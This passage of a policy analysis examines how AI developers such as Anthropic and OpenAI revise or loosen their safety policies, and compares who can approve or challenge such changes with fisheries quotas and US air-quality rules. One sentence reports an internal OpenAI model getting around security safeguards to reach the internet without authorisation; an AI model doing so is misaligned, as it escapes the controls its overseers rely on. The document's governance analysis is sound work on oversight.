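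A second argument for an exception is that removing a mandatory pause should make the company's own assessors more candid. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold would force a ruinous pause, they have a strong reason to find that it hasn't.

Nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it announced that it had met the automated R&D threshold, which fits this argument. The company might have been much slower to say so if the announcement had stopped its research. But its candour could have other explanations. Anthropic was selling shares at the time, and a company that hides a known risk from investors can face lawsuits. METR had also publicly raised the possibility that Anthropic had met the threshold five days before the announcement.

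Admitting that a threshold has been crossed is also less useful if the company does little in response. Suppose a company admits 30 percent of crossings under a rule that requires a demanding response, and 90 percent under a rule that requires less. The second rule reduces risk more only if its responses are more than a third as effective as those under the first. These numbers are invented, but defenders of the change have to show that more frequent admissions make up for weaker responses. Anthropic's determination added few new duties, so it doesn't yet help their case much.

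Critics, including Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, object that people relied on a promise they took to be unconditional. Someone who joined the company because of that promise, or who argued that it made regulation less urgent, cannot undo those decisions. Anthropic can answer that the escape clause was in a footnote anyone could read, but that is a poor defence if the company knew that most people had misunderstood the main text. GovAI argues that the company gave the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct it.

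The critics also argue that a pause would have signaled danger. GovAI thinks the signal would have been credible and might have pushed governments to solve the collective action problem. A Risk Report in which a company calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies a release would get much less attention.

GovAI analysts Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund first reacted rather negatively to the new policy, but their view changed as they studied it. They compared three options: keeping the promise and actually pausing, keeping it and using the escape clause, or dropping it openly and adding new measures. They preferred the last, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They also liked the Risk Reports and the promise to match competitors' better safeguards. They still worried that other companies would weaken their commitments without adding anything. They suggested that Anthropic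 could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals regardless of what its competitors did.

One of GovAI's reasons is weaker than it looks. Its analysts feared that a company using the escape clause would be tempted to understate how much risk it was adding. But the new policy also lets Anthropic proceed on the grounds that its models add little risk, so the temptation remains. Anthropic could also have kept the strict starting point and rewritten the escape clause to make it hard to abuse.

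### Slowing down without an agreement

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also try out a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable.

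The company had also transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than a hundred others, including several senior leaders, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

These steps are small compared with what Amodei wants from everyone. He proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic accepted between a sixth and a quarter of that on its own. The table shows roughly how far a competitor could advance in the meantime, using METR's estimate that the length of task a model can complete doubles every 3.6 months.

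| Step | Length | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial waiting period | 14 days | 9% |
| Anthropic's training delay | 6 weeks | 30% |
| Waiting period proposed for the law | 60 to 90 days | 46% to 77% |

Anthropic probably loses less than that, because its staff can keep using older models and doing other research. Investors seemed untroubled, and Nolan reports that the shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. This is weak evidence that investors reward caution, since the essay announcing the delay also covered Amodei's plans for legislation and one morning's trading reflects many things. Anthropic also had the money to wait. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that the company had raised 81 billion dollars in its share sale less than two weeks earlier.

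OpenAI had also held back. In September, it delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's leaders published their own call for limits. Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Yet they held back within three months of each other without a binding agreement, which is more restraint than a simple collective action model predicts.

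However, neither delay shows what a company would do if a careless competitor were about to overtake it. Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He argues that a leading company can influence the rest of the industry to adopt better practices, but concedes that staying ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws others into a race for superintelligence as well as a race for safety. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit while the industry's best safety practices are inadequate, especially since Amodei admits that a company can also influence others from second place.

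Anthropic also has not stated a test for ending its delay, so outsiders don't know what progress would satisfy Amodei in January. If a competitor releases a strong model over the winter and Anthropic then resumes training, outsiders will have no way to tell whether it did so because its safeguards were ready or because it was falling behind.

### One catch rule for every member

Fishing countries have the same problem, since a country that cuts its catch leaves more fish for the others. Southern bluefin tuna swim through the waters of several countries and the open ocean, so no country can protect them alone. In 1994, Australia, Japan and New Zealand set up a commission to manage them, which now has eight members.

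In the late 1990s the members couldn't agree on a catch limit, partly because they disagreed about whether the tuna were recovering. In 1998 Japan began what it called experimental fishing, and caught more than 1,400 tonnes on top of its usual quota. Japan said the data would reduce the uncertainty, while Australia and New Zealand considered it ordinary overfishing. They took the case to an international tribunal, which in 1999 ordered a halt to experimental fishing unless all three countries agreed or the catch counted against a quota. A second tribunal decided the next year that it had no jurisdiction, and the order lapsed. Then in 2006, reviews of market data suggested that Japan had exceeded its quota by large amounts for many years. Japan accepted a cut of about half to its quota.

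By 2011, scientists estimated that the spawning stock was at about 5 percent of its level before fishing. That year the commission adopted a formula for setting a total catch limit, which the members divide by agreed shares. Scientists had tested candidate formulas on simulated tuna populations, much as they had for whales. They tuned the chosen formula to give a 70 percent chance of rebuilding the spawning stock to 20 percent of its level before fishing by 2035.

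The commission replaced the formula in 2019, because the old one relied on aerial surveys of young tuna that had ended. It did so before it needed the next catch limit. The new formula aims for a 50 percent chance of reaching 30 percent by 2035, and uses three kinds of evidence:

- **Young fish.** Scientists take a tissue sample from two-year-olds, release them, and look for the same DNA in the next year's catch. If they sampled 5,000 fish and found 25 of them among 10,000 caught, they would estimate $5{,}000 \times 10{,}000 / 25$, or 2 million young tuna.
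- **Adults.** They use DNA to look for parents and offspring, or half-siblings, among the fish they sample. The more adults there are, the fewer related pairs they should find.
- **Catch rates.** They track how many tuna longline boats catch for a given amount of fishing.

The formula sets the limit for three years at a time and cannot change it by more than 3,000 tonnes. The commission normally decides more than a year before the new limit starts, so fishing companies can plan.

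| Years | Catch limit (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|
| 2010–11, before the formula | 9,449 |
| 2012 | 10,449 |
| 2013 | 10,949 |
| 2014 | 12,449 |
| 2015–17 | 14,647 |
| 2018–20 | 17,647 |
| 2021–23 | 17,647 |
| 2024–26 | 20,647 |

The catch limit more than doubled while the stock recovered. Scientists estimated the stock's breeding capacity at 5 percent of its original level in 2011 and 23 percent in 2023. They changed how they measured it between those years, so part of the rise may come from the new method.

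The members also agreed beforehand on when they could depart from the formula. Every year, their scientific committee checks for "exceptional circumstances", meaning conditions outside the range of the simulations. Examples include unusually few young fish, missing data, or new knowledge that would have changed the tests. If the committee finds any, it judges how serious they are and recommends a response. If the tuna are in danger, then under its guidelines the formula's limit becomes a maximum, so the exception can only lower the catch. The formula stays in place for later decisions unless the members replace it.

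The members also reduce their own catch to allow for fishing by outsiders. For 2018 to 2020, they set aside 306 tonnes a year of the total allowed catch for illegal and unregulated fishing by non-members. An AI developer that followed this approach would become more careful when a competitor was careless. In the earlier example, if one of five developers went from a 1 percent risk to 2 percent, the other four would each have to go from 1 percent to about 0.75 percent to keep the total the same. They couldn't keep compensating for long if the careless developer kept growing, but the example shows that they could respond without weakening their own safeguards.

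The tuna commission had advantages that AI companies lack. Its members are mostly governments bound by a treaty, and they tag and document the fish they catch. But they cooperated properly only after the stock had nearly collapsed, which would be too late to prevent an irreversible AI catastrophe. Like the duck hunters' rule, the formula has also not yet been tested by bad news. The painful reductions came before it existed, and it led to no cuts for any year up to 2026.

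### Writing a narrow exception

The tuna rules suggest four things to settle before a company needs an exception: the condition that allows it, the evidence required, the date it ends, and how to restore the original rule.

| Exception | Condition | Evidence | End date | Return to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency | A public case, as far as possible | None | Not stated |
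| Anthropic, 2024 | A competitor passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | None specified | None | Not stated |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirmation that the risks have changed | None | Not stated |
| Tuna commission | Conditions outside those tested | Yearly scientific review | The next review or catch decision | The formula remains the default |

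The missing end dates matter most. A competitor may release a model carelessly, then add safeguards or withdraw it within a few weeks. Without an end date, a developer that relaxed its own rule in response has no reason to reconsider that decision.

A narrower clause for biological weapons could let a developer relax a classifier if a competitor's model is already available and gives novices at least as much help as the developer's own model would without that classifier. An outside tester would have to show this by running the same tests on both models. The developer would restore the classifier after 90 days unless the tester repeated the comparison and got the same result. The developer would also announce the exception on the day it starts and give the test results to the government.

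The comparison has to cover the same kind of help. A competitor's model that can explain how to grow a known bacterium doesn't justify releasing one that can design a new virus. The clause also shouldn't cover the security of model weights or the control of models inside the company, because another developer's failure in these areas doesn't reduce the danger from the company's own models.

A company could object that 90 days is too short to plan a product around. That is a real drawback, but it also gives the company a reason to press its competitor or the government to fix the original problem.

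## Choosing who may loosen a rule and who can challenge it

A company that wants an exception to its own rule has an incentive to conclude that the exception is justified. Permanent changes to a safety policy create the same conflict of interest on a larger scale. The leaders who propose a change also judge the evidence for it, and the company often benefits.

Governments that limit fishing and air pollution have to decide who may loosen the limits and who can challenge that decision. An American fishing council cannot set a catch limit above the one its scientists recommend, but European fisheries ministers can and often have. The US Environmental Protection Agency can depart from its scientific advisers' recommendations on air quality, but it has to explain why, and a court can reject the explanation.

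### A ceiling on American catches

Eight regional councils propose most catch limits in US federal waters. Their members include fishermen and state officials, so some of the people who help set a limit would lose income if it were lower. In 2006 Congress barred councils from setting a limit above the level their scientific committees recommend, though they may set a lower one. Limits under this rule took effect for most stocks in 2010 and 2011.

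A fishery council chooses how much risk of overfishing to accept, up to 50 percent, and its scientific committee calculates the catch that matches that risk. This separates the political question of how much risk to take from the scientific question of how many fish there are.

Managers kept to the ceiling despite strong opposition from the industry, cutting the limit for cod in the Gulf of Maine by 77 percent, from 6,700 tonnes in 2012 to 1,550 in 2013. But the cod had still not recovered a decade later, probably because of earlier overfishing and warming water. Requiring managers to follow scientific advice can't help much if the advice comes too late.

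Nationwide, the share of assessed stocks that fishermen were catching too fast fell from about 17 percent in 2007 to 6 percent in 2023. The share whose populations had fallen too low went from about 24 to 18 percent. The ceiling can't explain all of the improvement, because Congress had already set deadlines for rebuilding depleted stocks in 1996.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to consider suspending, revising or repealing rules that burden the fishing industry. The order left the catch ceiling in place, since only Congress can remove it. But councils have a less visible way around the ceiling, because they appoint the members of the scientific committees that set it.

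### European ministers and scientific advice

Every year, fisheries ministers from the EU's member countries negotiate catch limits, mostly in December. They receive advice from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, an intergovernmental scientific body, and a proposal from the European Commission. Between 2001 and 2015, they set about seven in ten limits above the scientific advice. On average, limits exceeded that advice by 20 percent.

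The gap between the catch limits ministers set and those scientists advised narrowed from 33 percent in 2001 to 7 percent in 2015, although the scientists never gained a veto. In 2013 the EU also adopted a legal target of fishing every stock sustainably by 2020. It missed the target, but the share of north-east Atlantic stocks fished too heavily fell from roughly three quarters in the mid-2000s to about three in ten. So advice that ministers may ignore can still influence them, especially if anyone can compare their decision with it.

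The ministers were less willing to follow a rule when it meant closing a fishery. The Baltic Sea plan required catch limits that kept the chance of a stock falling below a critical level under 5 percent. In 2023 the Commission concluded that this ruled out targeted fishing for herring in the central Baltic. The ministers cut the quota by 43 percent instead, and before the end of the year the Commission proposed deleting the 5 percent rule.

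Courts have given the ministers a lot of freedom. In January 2024 the EU's Court of Justice upheld catch limits above zero for four stocks for which scientists had advised no catch. The ministers had reasonably argued that boats fishing for healthy stocks catch some of the depleted ones by accident, so a limit of zero would have closed the fisheries for healthy stocks too.

### Air quality standards

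The Clean Air Act tells the EPA to set standards that protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. The agency must review them every five years with advice from a committee of seven outside members. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that the EPA may not consider cost when it sets these standards. States can still consider cost when they decide how to meet them.

The standard for fine particles, which damage the heart and lungs, shows how the process works:

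| Year | Annual limit (micrograms per cubic metre) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 15 | The EPA set its first limit for fine particles |
| 2006 | 15 | It kept the limit, although its advisers had recommended 13 to 14 |
| 2012 | 12 | It tightened the limit after a court rejected its 2006 explanation |
| 2020 | 12 | It kept the limit after its advisers disagreed among themselves |
| 2024 | 9 | It tightened the limit after reconsidering the 2020 decision |

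The EPA's advisers could not block the 2006 decision, but the agency had to explain why it had rejected their advice. In 2009 a court found the explanation inadequate. Americans still waited six years for a stricter limit, but they might have waited much longer if no court could have enforced the duty to explain.

The five-year schedule also needed enforcement. The EPA has often missed it, and left its lead standard unchanged for thirty years before cutting it by 90 percent in 2008. Environmental groups have repeatedly sued to make the agency finish its reviews.

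Average fine-particle pollution has fallen by roughly 40 percent since 2000. Cleaner engines and the decline of coal account for much of the drop, and separate rules caused some of those changes.

The recent reversals mostly involved the EPA's advisers. In 2018 the agency disbanded a panel of particle-pollution experts that had supported its main advisory committee. New leaders dismissed the committee's members in 2021, and their successors did the same in 2025. In November 2025 the EPA asked a court to strike down its own 2024 limit, which would restore the old one without a new scientific review. A procedure for changing a rule offers little protection if officials can replace the reviewers or remove the rule another way.

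### How far the comparison goes

The American fishing record looks better than the European one, but the two systems differ in more than the ceiling. Many EU stocks move through several countries' waters. For 2026, scientists advised cutting the north-east Atlantic mackerel catch by 70 percent, after years in which the combined quotas of the EU and its neighbours had exceeded the advice. Britain, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed on a cut of 48 percent. A domestic ceiling could not have solved that problem, and AI companies are in a similar position because they compete across borders.

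Fisheries scientists and air quality experts can also collect their own data, whereas someone reviewing an unreleased AI model depends on the company for access. The councils, ministers and EPA act under laws they can't repeal, but an AI company can rewrite its voluntary policy, including its rules on who must approve changes.

### Who can change Anthropic's policy

Under version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in the changelog.

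The board can therefore stop a rule from being loosened, but the Trust can only advise against it. The Trust can also elect a majority of the seven directors, so if it thought the board had approved a bad change, it could eventually replace some of them. By then, the new rule might have governed several releases.

The trustees are more independent than the managers. Anthropic (2026) describes them as independent of both management and investors, and they hold no shares in the company. In October, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported one vacancy and four trustees: the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. The vacancy arose in August, when a trustee left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected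 his work as a trustee, but a waiting period before trustees could join the company would remove a possible reason for them to avoid conflict with it.

The Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions about models and receives reports of violations. This makes one person answerable for the policy, but an officer who has to defend an interpretation may find it convenient to propose a clarification that supports it.

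The board also has a smaller role in releases than in revisions. The chief executive and the officer decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and what it means for a model, then inform the board and the Trust. The report needs approval from both bodies only if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to a risk created by others. GovAI suggested requiring the board to approve the deployment of any model above a certain capability level, which would take little effort and put more people on record.

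### When outsiders review the evidence

Anthropic must obtain a full external review of a Risk Report if the company concludes that a model covered by the report has crossed the automated R&D threshold and the public version is "significantly redacted". A version is significantly redacted if readers can't tell from it whether they agree with the company's conclusions. The chief executive, the officer, the board and the Trust can each decide alone whether a report meets that definition, but the Trust can't declare that a model has crossed the threshold.

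Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an external review of all or part of any Risk Report, even if the two conditions don't hold. It also has to approve the reviewers. They need relevant expertise, and neither their organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Their organisation shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its income.

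Reviewers receive much more than the public does. Anthropic may redact the public report for several reasons:

- to obey the law or a contract
- to protect trade secrets
- to keep dangerous information from spreading
- to protect people's privacy

This list is not exhaustive, but the company must disclose each redaction and try to justify it briefly. It may withhold information from a reviewer only if the law forbids sharing it or if withholding it is necessary to preserve the company's legal rights.

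The reviewer then comments on the reasoning, the risks and the redactions without revealing confidential details. METR had a similar arrangement with Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic could remove non-public information from METR's review, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the removed information.

The timing leaves reviewers little chance to prevent a mistake. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days, so an objection could arrive 37 days after the board received the report. Executives have already approved the report before reviewers see it. Anthropic says it will work towards having the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this.

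Even a damning review wouldn't oblige Anthropic to change anything. METR publicly disagreed with the argument in the company's first Risk Report, and Anthropic gave a higher risk rating in the next one. Reviewers can have some effect without a veto, though Anthropic's models had also advanced between the two reports.

An external review covers a Risk Report, not a proposed change to the policy. If Anthropic loosened a threshold and then accurately reported that no model had crossed the new one, a reviewer could criticise the change, but Anthropic would not have had to consult the reviewer before making it.

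### What employees can report

Anthropic's staff can report suspected violations, anonymously or by name, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient has to be a director. The company promises to investigate, protect the person who reported from retaliation, and update the board every quarter. If it confirms a violation that involves a material safety risk, it has to tell the board promptly, but it can choose whether to tell the public.

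Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. This matters because at least 200 of them receive the unredacted Risk Report and can notice if the public version is misleading.

These channels are much better at catching broken rules than weakened ones. If a rule requires a test every three months, an employee can report a late test. If the company changes the interval to six months, the same delay is no longer a violation that an employee can report. The yearly outside compliance review has the same limit, since it checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the results were good. A company could close this gap by letting employees send objections to a proposed loosening directly to the board before it votes.

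### OpenAI's arrangements

OpenAI gives its chief executive more control over revisions. A Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, then the chief executive or a designee decides. The company's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster".

The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees this process and, according to OpenAI (2025), major model releases. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But a change at OpenAI goes ahead unless the board intervenes, while Anthropic requires its board's approval. Busy or poorly informed directors are therefore more likely to let a change through at OpenAI.

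Outside testing is also more discretionary, because OpenAI works with independent testers if it decides a release deserves deeper testing and suitable testers are available. Employees can raise concerns about violations. They can also ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information.

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It announced the latest rewrite only two weeks before OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level for hacking. OpenAI did act on early evidence about the model, but its expectation had no deadline that anyone could enforce.

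According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, the staff behind the framework, in July, but the company says the team remains. Either way, an advisory group depends on staff to run its tests, and the leaders it advises control those staff members' jobs.

### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance. The law also protects employees who work on these risks and report serious dangers.

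The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. According to Kahn, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. The maximum penalty for one violation is about a millionth of that, so bad publicity would probably hurt the company more.

The larger weakness is that SB 53 requires a justification without setting a standard for judging it. In 2009 a court could reject the EPA's reasons because the Clean Air Act specifies what an air quality standard has to achieve. The courts that rejected vague adaptive management plans also had a legal standard to apply. Under SB 53, a California judge could find that a developer failed to publish its reasons or lied about them, but would have much less basis for ruling that an honest reason was too weak to support the change.

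New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have prohibited developers from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The final law still requires developers to publish their frameworks and report serious incidents, in most cases within 72 hours.

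The EU goes further with its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed. Signatories must record how and why they changed their frameworks and send the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Signing is voluntary, but following the code is one way to comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. It can also order them to restrict or withdraw a model, but developers don't need its approval before changing a framework.

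These laws may not apply to the documents that people usually argue about. Anthropic uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its legal framework for California and the EU, while its Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach, which may go beyond the law. A company could therefore loosen its voluntary policy without having to justify the change under SB 53, as long as it left its legal framework unchanged.

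Still, a separate legal document can prevent a company from dropping a subject entirely. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its legal document has to address harmful manipulation because the EU's code covers it. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and has set no detailed capability levels for it. The legal document also covers nuclear and radiological weapons, which the Preparedness Framework no longer tracks as a main category.

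Consumer protection law can punish a company for falsely claiming to follow a policy, but it is less useful against a change that the company announces and applies only to the future. The Federal Trade Commission has objected to retroactive changes. In 2004, it acted against a company that had promised not to rent out customers' data, then rewrote the promise and applied the new version to data it already held. An AI company might face a similar complaint if it used a safeguard to sell a service and then quietly removed it.

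Securities law requires a company selling shares to be truthful about anything that would matter to an investor. Anthropic's *Announcements* records that the company began presenting its share offering to investors on 10 November 2026, the same day it disclosed that it had met its automated R&D threshold. The law can make a company disclose information that a voluntary policy would not. But it protects investors' money, and a looser safety rule that speeds up a release may be good for shareholders.

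### Explaining a change and blocking one

The table separates the power to stop a loosened rule in advance from the power to act against it later.

| Rule | Who can stop a loosening in advance | Who can act afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| US catch limits | The scientific committee, if a limit exceeds its advice | Federal courts |
| EU catch limits | No scientific body | EU courts, which give ministers wide discretion |
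| US air quality standards | No scientific body | Federal courts |
| Anthropic's policy | The board | The Trust, by replacing directors |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The chief executive or a delegate | The board |
| Framework under California's SB 53 | Nobody outside the company | The attorney general, over missing or false statements |
| Framework under the EU's AI Act | Nobody outside the company | The Commission, by fining the developer or restricting a model |

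No outsider can stop either company from loosening its voluntary policy. Anthropic writes that its industry recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must make a safety argument and whether that argument is adequate, but it hasn't given anyone that power over its own revisions.

### Whether a veto would slow needed corrections

A company can object that an outside veto would keep bad rules in place. Reviewers may know less than its engineers, and they lose nothing by being too cautious. AI also changes much faster than a fish stock, so if a committee took six months to decide on a test, the test could stop working before it ruled.

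In 2021 a large survey estimated that US waters in the Gulf of Mexico held about 110 million red snapper, roughly three times as many as scientists had thought. Anglers expected a much higher limit. The fishery's scientific committee raised its recommended catch by only 2 percent, from 15.1 to 15.4 million pounds, partly because many of the newly counted fish lived far from the reefs where people fish. Researchers later revised the estimate down to about 86 million, so some of the increase that the committee had been slow to act on turned out to be an error.

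The best reply to the objection is to require outside approval only for loosening a rule, so that a company could still tighten a threshold immediately if it discovered a new danger. American fishery councils already work this way, since they need no permission to set a catch limit below the scientists' ceiling.

Requiring approval to loosen a rule would still cause some delay, but it's hard to find a past revision for which the delay would have mattered much. When Anthropic moved from three-month to six-month testing in 2024, waiting another 60 days would have meant at most one more round of tests on the old schedule. The February 2026 rewrite wasn't urgent either, since someone at the company had been pushing for the approach behind it for about a year.

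Wrongly blocking a good change could cost more than the delay. Suppose that a reviewer blocks 80 percent of unjustified loosenings but also 20 percent of justified ones. Let $q$ be the share of proposals that are justified, $H$ the harm from adopting an unjustified one and $C$ the cost of losing a justified one. The veto does more good than harm if

$$0.8(1-q)H > 0.2qC$$

For a veto to be worthwhile, $H$ has to be at least a quarter of $C$ if half the proposals are justified, and at least 2.25 times $C$ if nine in ten are. The percentages are invented, but a veto is clearly more worthwhile for rules that guard against irreversible harm, and it would be a poor way to manage classifier settings.

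People will also disagree about what counts as loosening. Anthropic's May 2026 change to its threshold for novel weapons, for example, was stricter about damage but looser about some kinds of help. A workable test is whether the new rule would let the company train or release any model that the old one would have held back. The company could adopt the stricter part of a mixed change immediately and wait for approval of the looser part. If nobody can tell whether a change loosens a rule, the reviewer should treat it as a loosening.

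A veto might also discourage companies from making strict promises at all, a concern Mowshowitz raised about rules that can never be relaxed. Limiting the veto to a few important thresholds would reduce that risk, as would giving the reviewer a deadline. For example, the reviewer might have 60 days to approve a change or publish reasons for refusing, with the old rule in force until then. If the reviewer didn't respond in time, the change wouldn't count as approved, but the company could appeal to a second reviewer chosen in advance.

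At Anthropic, the Trust is the obvious candidate to hold a veto, because it already has access to the company and approves its external reviewers. The company could require the Trust's approval, rather than just consultation, to loosen a capability threshold or the safeguards attached to it. The trustees would need their own technical advisers and full access to the evidence, since Anthropic redacted from the public assessment much of what METR found most informative. Changes to the veto would also need the Trust's approval, or the board could remove the veto first and then loosen the threshold.
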